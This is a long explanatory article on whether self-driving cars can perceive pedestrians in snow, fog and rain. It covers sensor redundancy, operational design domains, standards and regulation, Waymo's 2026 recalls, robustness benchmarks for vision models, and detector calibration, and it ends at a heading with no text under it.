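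Weather can make two sensors' failures correlated even when no single event blinds both. Suppose it snows 1% of the time, and each sensor misses 1 pedestrian in 20 in snow and 1 in 2,000 otherwise. On average, each sensor misses about 1 pedestrian in 1,000. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, both sensors miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 400 in snow and about 1 time in 40,000 overall. About 99% of these double failures happen in snow.

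Extra cameras help if one breaks, but fog affects them all in the same way. Radar shares fewer causes of failure with a camera, which lowers β, the fraction of failures that have a common cause. Combining the sensors' data in a single fusion network can raise β again, because an error in that network affects the data from every sensor.

The arithmetic also assumes that the car brakes if either sensor detects someone. That rule roughly doubles false detections. Requiring both sensors to agree makes false detections rare but roughly doubles the misses. The Tesla in the Williston crash required both sensors to agree on objects it couldn't classify, so its second sensor couldn't make up for the first one missing such an object.

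### Waymo's sensors, and keeping them clean

Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, according to Waymo (2024). Their fields of view overlap and extend up to 500 metres. Engadget's *Waymo’s sixth-generation autonomous fleet has fewer sensors ‘without compromising safety’* reports that the previous generation had 29 cameras and 5 lidars.

Waymo (2026) says its main camera sensor has 17 megapixels, which lets the company cover the same surroundings with fewer cameras. Short-range lidars measure distances close to the car, where a cyclist or an opening door may be centimetres away. Waymo says it redesigned the lidar to penetrate weather and road spray better, and wrote new radar software for rain and snow.

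Cleaning matters because a driverless taxi has no driver to scrape ice off the sensors. Waymo's fifth-generation system already had wipers and nozzles, according to Waymo (2020). The newer system has automatic cleaning and heating elements, which Waymo says let the car keep working without pulling over. The company can also change the cleaning equipment for colder cities. Waymo's *From the road* (2025) lists these mechanisms as part of the company's preparation for winter in Minneapolis.

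Heating and cleaning reduce the failures that sensors share by removing snow before it can block several sensors. But Waymo doesn't say in its descriptions how much snow the system can clear per minute or how often a sensor still becomes blocked.

### What would settle the dispute

The disagreement is about how often bad weather leaves too little information in the camera images while another sensor still has enough. Elluswamy's claim that cameras capture enough is plausible for light fog but not for a lens covered in frost. A camera-only car with a frosted lens could still be safe if it detected the problem and stopped, but it would complete fewer trips. US regulators are investigating whether Tesla's system detects such problems in time.

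Crash records cannot isolate the effect of the sensors. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports a low rate of serious crashes, which may be partly due to the extra sensors, but Waymo also differs from Tesla in its maps, software and choice of roads.

A direct test would put all the sensors on the same cars and record winter drives. One side would train its best software on the camera data alone, and the other would train its best on the data from every sensor. Testers would then count the pedestrians each version failed to detect in time for the car to stop, separately for fog, falling snow and blocked sensors. They would also count false detections. The test would need to include weather that neither version had trained on.

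The test would also have to be large. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 20,000, testers need about 60,000 encounters without a miss. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 400 in snow, they need only about 1,200 such encounters, but all of them must be in snow.

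## The case for limiting when and where the machine operates

Better training and extra sensors make perception failures in snow rarer, but some will remain. Safety engineers therefore list the conditions in which they expect perception to fail and keep the car out of them.

In the earlier example of two sensors, about 99% of the double misses happened in the 1% of the time when it snowed. A car that never drove in snow would cut its rate of double misses from about 1 in 40,000 encounters to 1 in 4 million, and would give up only 1% of its driving. But it would have to avoid snow reliably. If it avoided only nine-tenths of the snow, the rate would fall to about 1 in 360,000, a ninefold improvement instead of a hundredfold one.

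### Writing down the limits

An operational design domain can restrict places, road types, speeds, times of day, traffic and weather. The table shows the weather limits in an invented domain for a driverless city taxi.

| Condition | Normal operation | Restricted operation | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Over 200 m | 100 to 200 m | Under 100 m |
| Snowfall | Under 1 cm per hour | 1 to 3 cm per hour | Over 3 cm per hour |
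| Road surface | Dry or wet | Slush or packed snow | Ice, or snow that hides the kerbs |
| Sensor covers | Clear | Partly covered, cleaning under way | A forward camera or lidar still blocked after cleaning |
| What the car does | Drives at up to 65 km/h | Drives at up to 50 km/h | Minimal risk manoeuvre |

The worst condition determines whether the car is within its operating domain, so ice alone puts it outside, even in perfect visibility. Snowfall has its own row because it affects how fast snow builds up on the sensors.

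The speed limits come from the braking-distance formula, with the car's reaction time of t seconds added:

v t + v² / (2 μ g) ≤ r

The designers assume that the detection range, r, is half the visibility. With visibility of 100 metres and a reaction time of half a second, the highest safe speed on packed snow is 52 km/h, which the designers round down to 50. On ice, with a friction coefficient μ of about 0.1, the limit would be 34 km/h, and the car might not hold its lane in a bend.

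The operator and the car then apply the table in a loop:

1. Before a trip, the operator compares forecasts and road reports with the table and refuses rides that would leave the domain.
2. On the road, the car estimates the visibility, the grip of its tyres and the state of its sensor covers.
3. If any value enters the restricted column, the car slows down.
4. If any value leaves the domain, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. It heads for a car park or side street if it can reach one, otherwise for the edge of the road, and stops in its lane only as a last resort.
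5. It sets off again only after conditions have been clearly better for a while, for example with visibility above 130 metres for ten minutes. Otherwise a car in patchy fog would keep stopping and starting.

Step 2 is the hardest, because a car with poor sight has to judge how poor its sight is.

A fixed limit can also be stricter than some situations require. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines how sensor noise affects vision-language-action models that drive. A single noise limit for all situations was stricter than necessary in four of six driving scenarios. The paper proposes a separate limit for each scenario, and a second limit on the share of severe errors, because two kinds of noise can cause the same average error but different numbers of severe ones. Similarly, a taxi might need 100 metres of visibility on a road that people cross on foot, but less in a slow queue.

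### Frost on a lens under ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, gives engineers a procedure for finding such limits. For example, frost forms on a camera's cover on a cold, damp night (the triggering condition). The detector cannot find pedestrians in the blurred image (the functional insufficiency), so the car does not brake, and if someone is crossing, it hits them. If the designers never required the car to check for frost, the specification was insufficient too. The standard's 2021 draft gives a sensor blocked by ice as an example of a problem that can lead to hazardous behaviour and so calls for a fallback.

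The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, depending on whether the engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| Area | Known? | Hazardous? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Thin frost that a heater melts before the car sets off |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Frost that forms faster than the heater can melt it |
| 3 | No | Yes | Frost inside the lens cover, which nobody has considered |
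| 4 | No | No | An unfamiliar pattern of frost that the detector happens to cope with |

Frost inside the cover is plausible. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how a crack in a lens can let moisture condense. The paper places this case between two standards, because ISO 26262 covers the broken part and ISO 21448 covers the effect of the weather.

The engineers aim to shrink Areas 2 and 3. A winter test might reveal the frost inside the cover and so move it from Area 3 to Area 2. They can then change the system, for example by sealing the cover better. They can also hand control to a person or restrict the function, for example with a rule against driving in freezing fog. ISO lists "functional restrictions" among its measures.

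Nobody can show that no unknown, unsafe scenarios remain (Area 3 in ISO 21448). According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, developers need evidence that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and that unknown, unsafe ones are sufficiently unlikely. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 also added a chapter on monitoring for problems once the cars are in use.

The main weakness of a written operating domain is that engineers cannot exclude a condition they have not thought of. They can reduce the problem by listing the conditions in which the car may drive instead of those in which it may not. A car allowed to drive only in rain, light snow and clear air should stop in volcanic ash, even if no engineer considered ash, but this requires the car to distinguish ash from rain.

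*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO 21448 suggests turning an acceptable level of risk for the vehicle into requirements for each component, but is vague about how to do this. A company might decide how many serious crashes per billion kilometres it can accept and still not know how often its frost detector can be allowed to fail.

### What other standards and the law add

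Two other standards cover parts of the problem that ISO 21448 treats only briefly. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the data used to train and test it. If a taxi's domain includes freezing weather, its developers should be able to show that the data include it too. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a step below a full international standard.) UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The argument has to cover what happens when the vehicle leaves its domain. Neither document sets a minimum visibility or a maximum snowfall.

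TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* explains that under EU law, authorities approve a system for a stated domain, including its weather, and the vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre at the boundary. The EU also limits most fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations a year for each type. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* opened the way to unlimited numbers, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. Under the new rules, if a positioning error makes the car seem to have left its domain, it may carry on once it has confirmed that it is still inside.

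On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, says the main requirement is that the system be at least as safe as a competent human driver within its domain. If the system relies on a person to take over and that person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a controlled, safe state.

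One set, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, takes effect only as countries write it into their own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, provides for participating countries to recognise one another's approvals, but it was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it takes effect around the end of January 2027.

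Officials are still working out details such as what a car should record, and when its system should switch off, once it has stopped after leaving its domain. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper on these questions among the October documents. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules as a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

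In the United States, NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is voluntary, and the agency is taking comments on a new version until July 2027. States can go further. California's Department of Motor Vehicles can limit where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars may drive, under rules described in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

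### Floodwater in San Antonio

Waymo's record in 2026 is a practical test of this approach. On 20 April, one of its taxis, which was empty, came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 mph (64 km/h), according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it.

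Waymo restricted its cars the same day. It used weather controls and changes to its maps to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles.

The car detected the water but made the wrong decision about it. The recall report gives no cause, but it limits the defect to faster roads. Stopping is more dangerous there, so the designers may have been trying to avoid a rear-end crash. Whatever the reason, a car that recognises a hazard also needs a rule that makes it stop.

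The new limits reached every affected car within a day, but on 11 May NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) still described a permanent repair as under development. A strong practical argument for limits is that a company can impose them as soon as it learns of a danger, before it knows how to correct the software.

### Closed freeways

A second recall involved road works instead of weather, but it also concerned cars entering places they should have stayed out of. According to Neowin's *Waymo recalls self-driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones*, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway work zones in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Parks reports in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* that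 Waymo suspended all freeway service the next day and recalled about 4,000 vehicles.

The problem recurred after Waymo returned to the freeways. Three of its cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November. Paoletto (2026) writes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state cited "recurring incursions" into work zones despite earlier corrections. The state also cited a car that had tried to pass police vehicles as they slowed traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no vehicles collided in the Route 101 incident.

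Waymo then paused freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the five areas that had them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Taking the cars off freeways altogether keeps them out of closed sections without requiring them to recognise anything. Once they returned, they had to detect each closure themselves, and some did not. The Phoenix closures were planned, so an operator with the road authority's schedule could have kept its cars out even if they misread every sign. An operator can likewise act on a weather forecast before the cars set off, but only the car can detect frost that forms on its lens during a trip.

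### Storms in the Bay Area and snow in Denver

ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November because of forecasts of heavy rain and unusually high tides. The tides were due to peak on Tuesday and Wednesday, so the cars were off the road before the worst flooding was likely. City officials had also asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

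Snow will test the company's limits more severely. *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026) reports that Waymo opened its Denver service on 1 September, at first to selected riders. TNW puts Denver's average snowfall at about 56 inches (142 centimetres) a year, although the long-term average at the city's airport is 47 inches. Nashville, the coldest city Waymo had served until then, gets less than five inches a year.

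In October 2025, Waymo wrote that its cars could already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was using the same methods to prepare them for snow. A company can therefore expand its cars' operating domain as it gathers evidence. But TNW reports that at the Denver launch Waymo did not say whether its cars would drive in snow, only that they are built to stop safely when conditions deteriorate.

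The public cannot tell whether a winter with few crashes in Denver means that self-driving cars drive well in snow or that they stay parked. To find out, it would need the number of miles driven and the number of crashes in each kind of weather.

### Objections to stopping

Weather can change during a trip. Suppose visibility falls from 200 metres to 100 metres in one minute, and the next side street is 300 metres away. At 30 km/h the car needs 36 seconds to get there, and visibility falls by 60 metres in that time. To arrive before visibility drops below 100 metres, the car has to head for the side street while visibility is still at least 160 metres. Defenders of limits reply that engineers can build in such a margin, although the car will then make more unnecessary stops.

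The margin may still be too small when conditions change suddenly. In Aksoy's drive through wet snow, the lidar and camera deteriorated noticeably within 8.5 seconds. A car at 30 km/h covers only about 70 metres in that time.

Stopping can also cause a crash. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines remotely driven cars that brake to a halt when the connection fails. In its simulation, the risk of a rear-end collision was not negligible. The paper adds that a fallback that cannot safely handle foreseeable situations may itself count as an insufficiency of specification under ISO 21448.

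Snow makes stopping in a lane more dangerous. Suppose a taxi has stopped in its lane on packed snow, and a driver approaching at 50 km/h first sees it from 50 metres away. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, their car hits the taxi at about 25 km/h. If the taxi had kept moving at 20 km/h, the driver could have slowed to its speed after closing only 27 of the 50 metres. A car that can still detect some of its surroundings should therefore usually creep to a safer place before it stops. It must first check that the way is clear. A Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a woman while it was pulling over.

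A car with no usable sensors can only brake gently in its lane and switch on its hazard lights, which is dangerous but probably better than driving blind. Designers can make this situation rarer by requiring the car to leave the road while it still has one good sensor.

A storm can also stop a whole fleet at once. Breakdowns normally affect one car at a time, so a company needs few recovery crews. If a sudden squall stops 500 taxis across a city and 20 crews can each move two an hour, clearing them takes more than 12 hours. Until then, the stopped taxis may block snowploughs and ambulances. California now requires companies to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, but a car that has stopped because its cameras are blocked may be unable to leave. Remote staff may also be unable to help, because they see the street through the same cameras.

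The best reply to this objection is to withdraw the fleet early, as Waymo did before the November storm. That works for forecast storms, but less well for a local squall or a patch of freezing fog. California's new rules require companies to report immobilised vehicles, which should show how common the problem is.

Withdrawing automated taxis early protects people from the cars' failures, but some of those who cannot get a taxi will drive themselves, and Waymo argues that people need reliable transport most in winter. Early withdrawal therefore prevents injuries overall only if the automated cars drive worse than human drivers in that weather.

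## Does clear-weather performance predict performance in snow?

A company deciding whether its cars may drive in snow usually has far more test results from clear weather than from snow. The clear-weather results often show which of several similar detectors will do better in snow, but they are a much poorer guide to how many pedestrians a detector will miss there.

### ImageNet-C

The first broad test of this kind used ordinary photographs instead of street scenes. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) took test photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories, and used a computer to damage them in 15 ways. Four of the corruptions (snow, frost, fog and brightness) imitate weather or daylight. The other 11 are kinds of noise, blur and digital damage, such as heavy compression. Each corruption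 has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. Together these images form ImageNet-C, the test set in the AugMix experiments. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on its corruptions, so that the test would measure how networks perform on new kinds of damage.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the scoring compares each network with AlexNet, a network from 2012. The corruption error for a corruption c is

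CE_c = (E_1 + E_2 + E_3 + E_4 + E_5) / (A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + A_4 + A_5)

where E_s is the percentage of images that the network gets wrong at severity s, and A_s is the same figure for AlexNet. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, and lower is better.

Suppose a network gets 45%, 60%, 68%, 77% and 88% of images wrong at the five severities of snow. These errors add up to 338. AlexNet's average error in snow was 86.7%, so its five errors add up to 433.5. The network's corruption error for snow is 338 / 433.5, or 78%. ResNet-50, a widely used network, also had a corruption error of 78% for snow in the first results, with 75% for frost and 66% for fog. Its mean corruption error was 76.7%.

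ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet in snow because it was also better on undamaged images, where it got 23.9% wrong compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Snow added about 44 percentage points to ResNet-50's error and about 43 to AlexNet's. Several years of better networks had therefore lowered the error in snow without reducing the amount that snow adds. Some larger networks lost less accuracy when images were corrupted. ResNeXt-101 had a mean corruption error of 62.2%, and the corruptions added only about four-fifths as much error as they did for AlexNet.

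*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) applied the same corruptions to tasks closer to driving. It tested 61 object detectors and 76 segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, and scored each model under the corruption that lowered its accuracy most. Over the years, these worst-case scores had risen more slowly than scores on undamaged images. Segmentation models built on transformers, a newer type of network, did better under corruption than older designs. Even InternImage, which did better than the others, lost a lot of accuracy.

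### Texture and shape

People have little trouble with most of these images. One explanation is that networks rely on an object's surface pattern, while people rely on its shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed the images to people and four networks, including ResNet-50. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96% of people's and 22% of ResNet-50's matched the shape. If a network recognises cars by their surface pattern, a layer of snow hides much of what it relies on.

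Training can change this preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated what the object was. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. It also performed better under almost every distortion they tested except blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that training on both the original and repainted images cut ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 69.3%.

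Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the explanation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the second object's texture also covered the background of the combined images, which favoured texture. People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from images at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the squares, which destroys small pieces of outline. On the shuffled images, people kept 76% of their accuracy, a ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62%, and a version of CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, kept 76%.

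The newer experiment is more convincing because it doesn't force the network to choose between two conflicting clues, although shuffling the squares also creates false edges. It suggests a different reason for failures in snow. Flakes break up the short stretches of outline that older networks depend on and add thousands of small edges that belong to no object. Neither experiment used snow, so this is an inference. If it is right, the weakness comes largely from how people train networks, and newer models should have less of it.

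### When accuracy follows a line

A network that loses accuracy in snow may still lose it predictably. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large networks, and tested them on familiar data and on data that differed in some way. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models often fell close to a straight line:

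Φ⁻¹(accuracy in new conditions) = a Φ⁻¹(accuracy in familiar conditions) + b

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, stretches the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%. Without it, the line would curve as accuracy approached its limit. The slope a and the offset b depend on the change in conditions.

Suppose a is 1 and b is −0.8 for a change from clear weather to snow. A model that is right 90% of the time in clear weather would then be right about 68% of the time in snow, and one that is right 95% of the time in clear weather would be right about 80% of the time in snow. A 5-point improvement in clear weather would therefore bring a 12-point improvement in snow.

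The line accounted for 99% of the variation among 790 models tested on small photographs with artificial fog, and 98% among models that classified satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

According to *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a company can use such a line only if the line exists and its slope and offset are known. To find them, the company has to test several models on labelled snow data. It can then estimate the next model's performance in snow from a clear-weather test alone.

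The line does not always exist. Miller and colleagues also trained models to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Models that were 95% accurate at those hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at a new one. The linear relationship was also weak for some artificial corruptions, especially random pixel noise. On wildlife camera photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Engineers therefore can't assume that a line measured on one family of detectors holds for another. The driving models that Fu and colleagues tested differ in many such ways, and their rankings on clear and snowy images agreed only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.38, with 17 of 55 pairs reversed).

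### Estimating accuracy without labels

A fleet of cars can record snowy images much faster than people can label them, so a method that estimates accuracy from unlabelled images would be valuable. One such method, average thresholded confidence, works in three steps:

1. Engineers test the model on labelled clear-weather images. Suppose it is right on 90% of them.
2. They find the confidence that 90% of those images exceed, for example 0.7.
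3. They run the model on unlabelled snowy images and count how many exceed 0.7. If 65% do, they estimate that the model is right on 65% of them.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. The table groups the methods by what they measure and adds one way snow could make each group's results misleading.

| What the methods measure | Number of methods | How snow could mislead them |
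|---|---|---|
| How strongly the outputs favour particular classes | 5 | The model may be confidently wrong |
| How far apart the classes lie in the network's internal features | 1 | Snowy posts and snowy people may form one tight group |
| Whether the answer survives small changes to the image | 1 | A blocked camera gives the same wrong answer every time |
| How often different models agree | 1 | Models trained on the same clear images may share their mistakes |
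| Whether the predicted mix of classes matches the usual mix | 2 | Fewer people may be out walking in a snowstorm |

Most of the methods did well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural changes, such as a new camera location or a different region. Earlier studies had tested them mainly on artificial corruptions, which made them look more reliable than they are. The methods also estimate the accuracy of classifiers, which give an answer for every image. A detector that misses a pedestrian returns no box, so there is no score to count.

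Better methods may follow, but none can work for every possible change in conditions. A model's accuracy is

accuracy = Σ P(x) P(y = f(x) | x)

where the sum runs over all possible images x, f(x) is the model's answer and y is the truth. Unlabelled data show how common each image is, P(x), and what the model answers. They contain nothing about P(y = f(x) | x), the chance that the answer is right.

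Suppose a car records 1,000 snowy images on a country road and another 1,000 near a school. Each image contains a faint upright shape, which the model labels a post. On the country road, 900 of the shapes are posts, so the model is right 90% of the time. Near the school, only 400 are posts and the rest are children, so it is right 40% of the time. If the two sets of images look the same, any method that estimates accuracy using only the images and the model's outputs must give the same estimate for both places, and that estimate will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

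Every method therefore needs an assumption that links the new conditions to the old ones. Average thresholded confidence, for example, assumes that the share of answers with confidence above 0.7 equals the share that are correct in snow, as it did in clear weather. A common weaker assumption is that images that look the same mean the same thing in both conditions. This doesn't help if the clear-weather data contain no images that look like the snowy ones. The only way to check such an assumption is to label some snowy images, though a few hundred may be enough to reveal a large error.

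### Five detectors in real weather

Mahin and colleagues did have labels for snow. They trained their five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of American driving videos, and took the fog, rain, snow and night images from ACDC, a European collection. The table gives mean average precision over four classes: cars, buses, trucks and people.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Robustness index |
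|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| DETR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

The robustness index is the average of the four bad-weather and night scores, divided by the clear score. For YOLO11m, the average is 0.51 and the clear score is 0.68, so the index is 0.75. Mahin and colleagues call an index of at least 0.90 highly robust and one below 0.70 weak.

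The clear-weather ranking predicted the snow ranking well. Only one of the ten pairs of detectors changed order, with Faster R-CNN overtaking YOLOv8n. The agreement is less informative because DETR was so far behind the others that its four pairs were unlikely to change. Clear-weather performance predicted the size of the loss less well. In snow, Faster R-CNN lost 16% of its clear-weather score, while the other four lost 23 to 24%.

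The index measures how much of its clear-weather performance a detector keeps in bad weather, so a detector that performs worse in clear weather can have a higher index without being the better choice. Faster R-CNN has the highest index, but YOLO11m and YOLOv8m perform better in every kind of weather.

A detector with higher average precision can still miss more people, which is the failure that matters most for safety. YOLO11m had the higher average precision, but at the settings that Mahin and colleagues used, it found 47% of the people in the snow images, while Faster R-CNN found 56%. Faster R-CNN also made more false detections, since only 32% of the people it reported were real, compared with 81% for YOLO11m.

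The largest loss in the study was DETR's 62.9% at night. That figure depends heavily on a few vehicles, because each class counts equally however many objects it has. The next table shows the number of objects in each class and the range of losses across the five detectors.

| Class | Number in snow | Loss in snow | Number at night | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2,371 | 0 to 0.5% | 2,000 | 22 to 34% |
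| People | 778 | 1 to 11% | 829 | 35 to 49% |
| Trucks | 173 | 24 to 40% | 22 | 73 to 91% |
| Buses | 68 | 45 to 66% | 57 | 77 to 88% |

At night, 22 trucks and 57 buses determine half of the score. Each of the three YOLO models found 5 of the 22 trucks, or 23%, but with so few trucks the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 43%. If only cars and people are counted, DETR's loss at night is about 39% instead of 62.9%, and YOLO11m's loss in snow is about 4% instead of 24%.

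That 4% doesn't prove that snow is nearly harmless, because the snowy and clear images come from different datasets. European buses may look different from American ones, which could explain part of the loss for buses, and the people in ACDC may be easier or harder to detect than those in BDD100K for reasons unrelated to weather. All five detectors scored higher for buses in fog than in clear American scenes, which suggests that European buses are not the problem, but the fog images contain only 23 buses, too few to settle the question. Comparing snowy and clear images of the same streets would be a better test.

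### Artificial snow and real snow

Computers can add snow to clear images, which keeps the street the same and costs very little. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether results on artificially altered images carry over to real weather. They used segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries. They ran each model on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at medium severity, and on the real weather images in ACDC. They then calculated the correlation between the models' scores on the two sets, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

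| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Based on the squared correlations, models' scores on artificial snow account for about 75% of the variation in their scores on real snow, but scores on artificial fog account for only about 12% of the variation on real fog. The poor result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter. The frost corruption lays a picture of frost over the image, but ACDC has no category for frost on the lens, so this study cannot show whether artificial frost predicts failures behind real frost.

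Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real conditions when comparing models, though not for every condition. Their result for snow supports this, but it may also reflect general model quality, since a better model will tend to do better in both artificial and real snow even if the two look different. Ruling this out would require showing that scores in artificial snow predict scores in real snow better than clear-weather scores do. The weak correlation for fog suggests that general quality is not the whole explanation, because it should have raised that correlation too.

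A high correlation also doesn't show how much performance drops. If every model loses 10 points in artificial snow and 30 in real snow, the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, but a company that relied on the artificial test would badly underestimate the danger.

*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) extends artificial corruption to driving video. It starts with ten clips of about four seconds each, recorded from a car in Michigan in April 2026. A program adds 12 kinds of damage, including snow, fog, glare and a partly blocked lens, to each clip at five severities, which makes 600 damaged clips. Each lines up pixel for pixel with its clean original, so any change in a detector's output comes from the damage alone. Mahin and colleagues' comparison lacks this control. Because the clips are video, engineers can also check whether a tracker keeps tracking a pedestrian whom the detector misses for a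 few frames.

DRIVE-C also gives each clip a health score from 0 to 1, calculated from the type and strength of the damage. In principle, a car could estimate this score from its camera and look up how well its detector performs at that level. Aher tested a network that makes this estimate, and its average score fell only from 0.37 in the lightest snow to 0.26 in the heaviest. For snow, the correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.29, compared with 0.77 for underexposed video. The network also gave one undamaged night clip a score of 0.15, lower than many damaged clips.

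The dataset has no boxes around people or vehicles, so testers can't count missed pedestrians directly. They could treat a detector's results on the clean clip as the reference and count what disappears when the program adds snow, but they would leave out anyone it had missed in the clean clip. Ten short clips also contain few pedestrians. Each damaged clip has only one kind of damage, but a drive through a snowstorm at night combines falling snow, low light and a wet lens.

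## Can a system tell when it cannot see?

A car can respond to poor visibility by slowing down, pulling over or handing control to a person only if it detects that its sensor data is no longer good enough. Degradation detection is meant to do this, but it is hard because the monitor often uses the same images as the object detector, so the same conditions can mislead both.

### Calibration

The confidence score is the obvious place to look for a warning. If a detector is well calibrated, boxes with a score of 0.8 turn out right eight times in ten. The usual measure of how far a detector falls short of this is the expected calibration error. A program sorts the detections into groups by confidence and calculates

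ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

where n_b is the number of detections in group b, N is the total number, acc_b is the share of the group that is right and conf_b is the group's average confidence. The table gives invented results for 1,000 detections in each kind of weather.

| Average confidence | Detections, clear | Right, clear | Detections, snow | Right, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 58% | 400 | 45% |
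| 0.80 | 300 | 78% | 350 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 94% | 250 | 85% |

In clear weather, the gaps are 2, 2 and 1 percentage points, and their weighted average is 1.5 points, an ECE of 0.015. In snow, the gaps are 15, 20 and 10 points, and the ECE is 0.155. The detector's confidence falls in snow, since fewer detections land in the highest-confidence group, but its accuracy falls further. Networks are often overconfident on damaged images because training rewards high confidence.

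A common fix, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw output by a constant T before converting it to a score. In the example, a T of 3.4 would turn a score of 0.80 into 0.60, which is correct for snow. But it would also turn 0.95 into 0.70, although 85% of those detections are right. No value of T can correct the lowest group, because temperature scaling cannot move a score from above 0.5 to below it. The same T would also pull scores far too close to 0.5 in clear weather.

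Mahin and colleagues measured ECE as well as accuracy when they tested their five detectors in bad weather. They warn that overconfident predictions can add risk even when accuracy remains acceptable. But ECE covers only the boxes that a detector returns, so even a perfectly calibrated detector can miss more pedestrians without becoming less confident. In snow, YOLO11m found fewer people, but its precision for people rose. A calibrated detector's average confidence equals its precision, so if YOLO11m's scores had been perfectly calibrated, its average confidence would have gone up as it missed more people.

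### Warning signals

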